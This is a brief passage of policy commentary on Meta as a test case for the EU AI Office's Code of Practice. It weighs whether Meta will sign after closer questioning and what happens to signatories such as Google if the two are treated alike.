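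Meta is another test case. If it signs the Code after a period of closer questioning, the questioning probably had some effect. If it stays out, it evidently still finds the questions less burdensome than the commitments. And if the AI Office treats Meta the same as Google, which signed, signatories will have less reason to remain.
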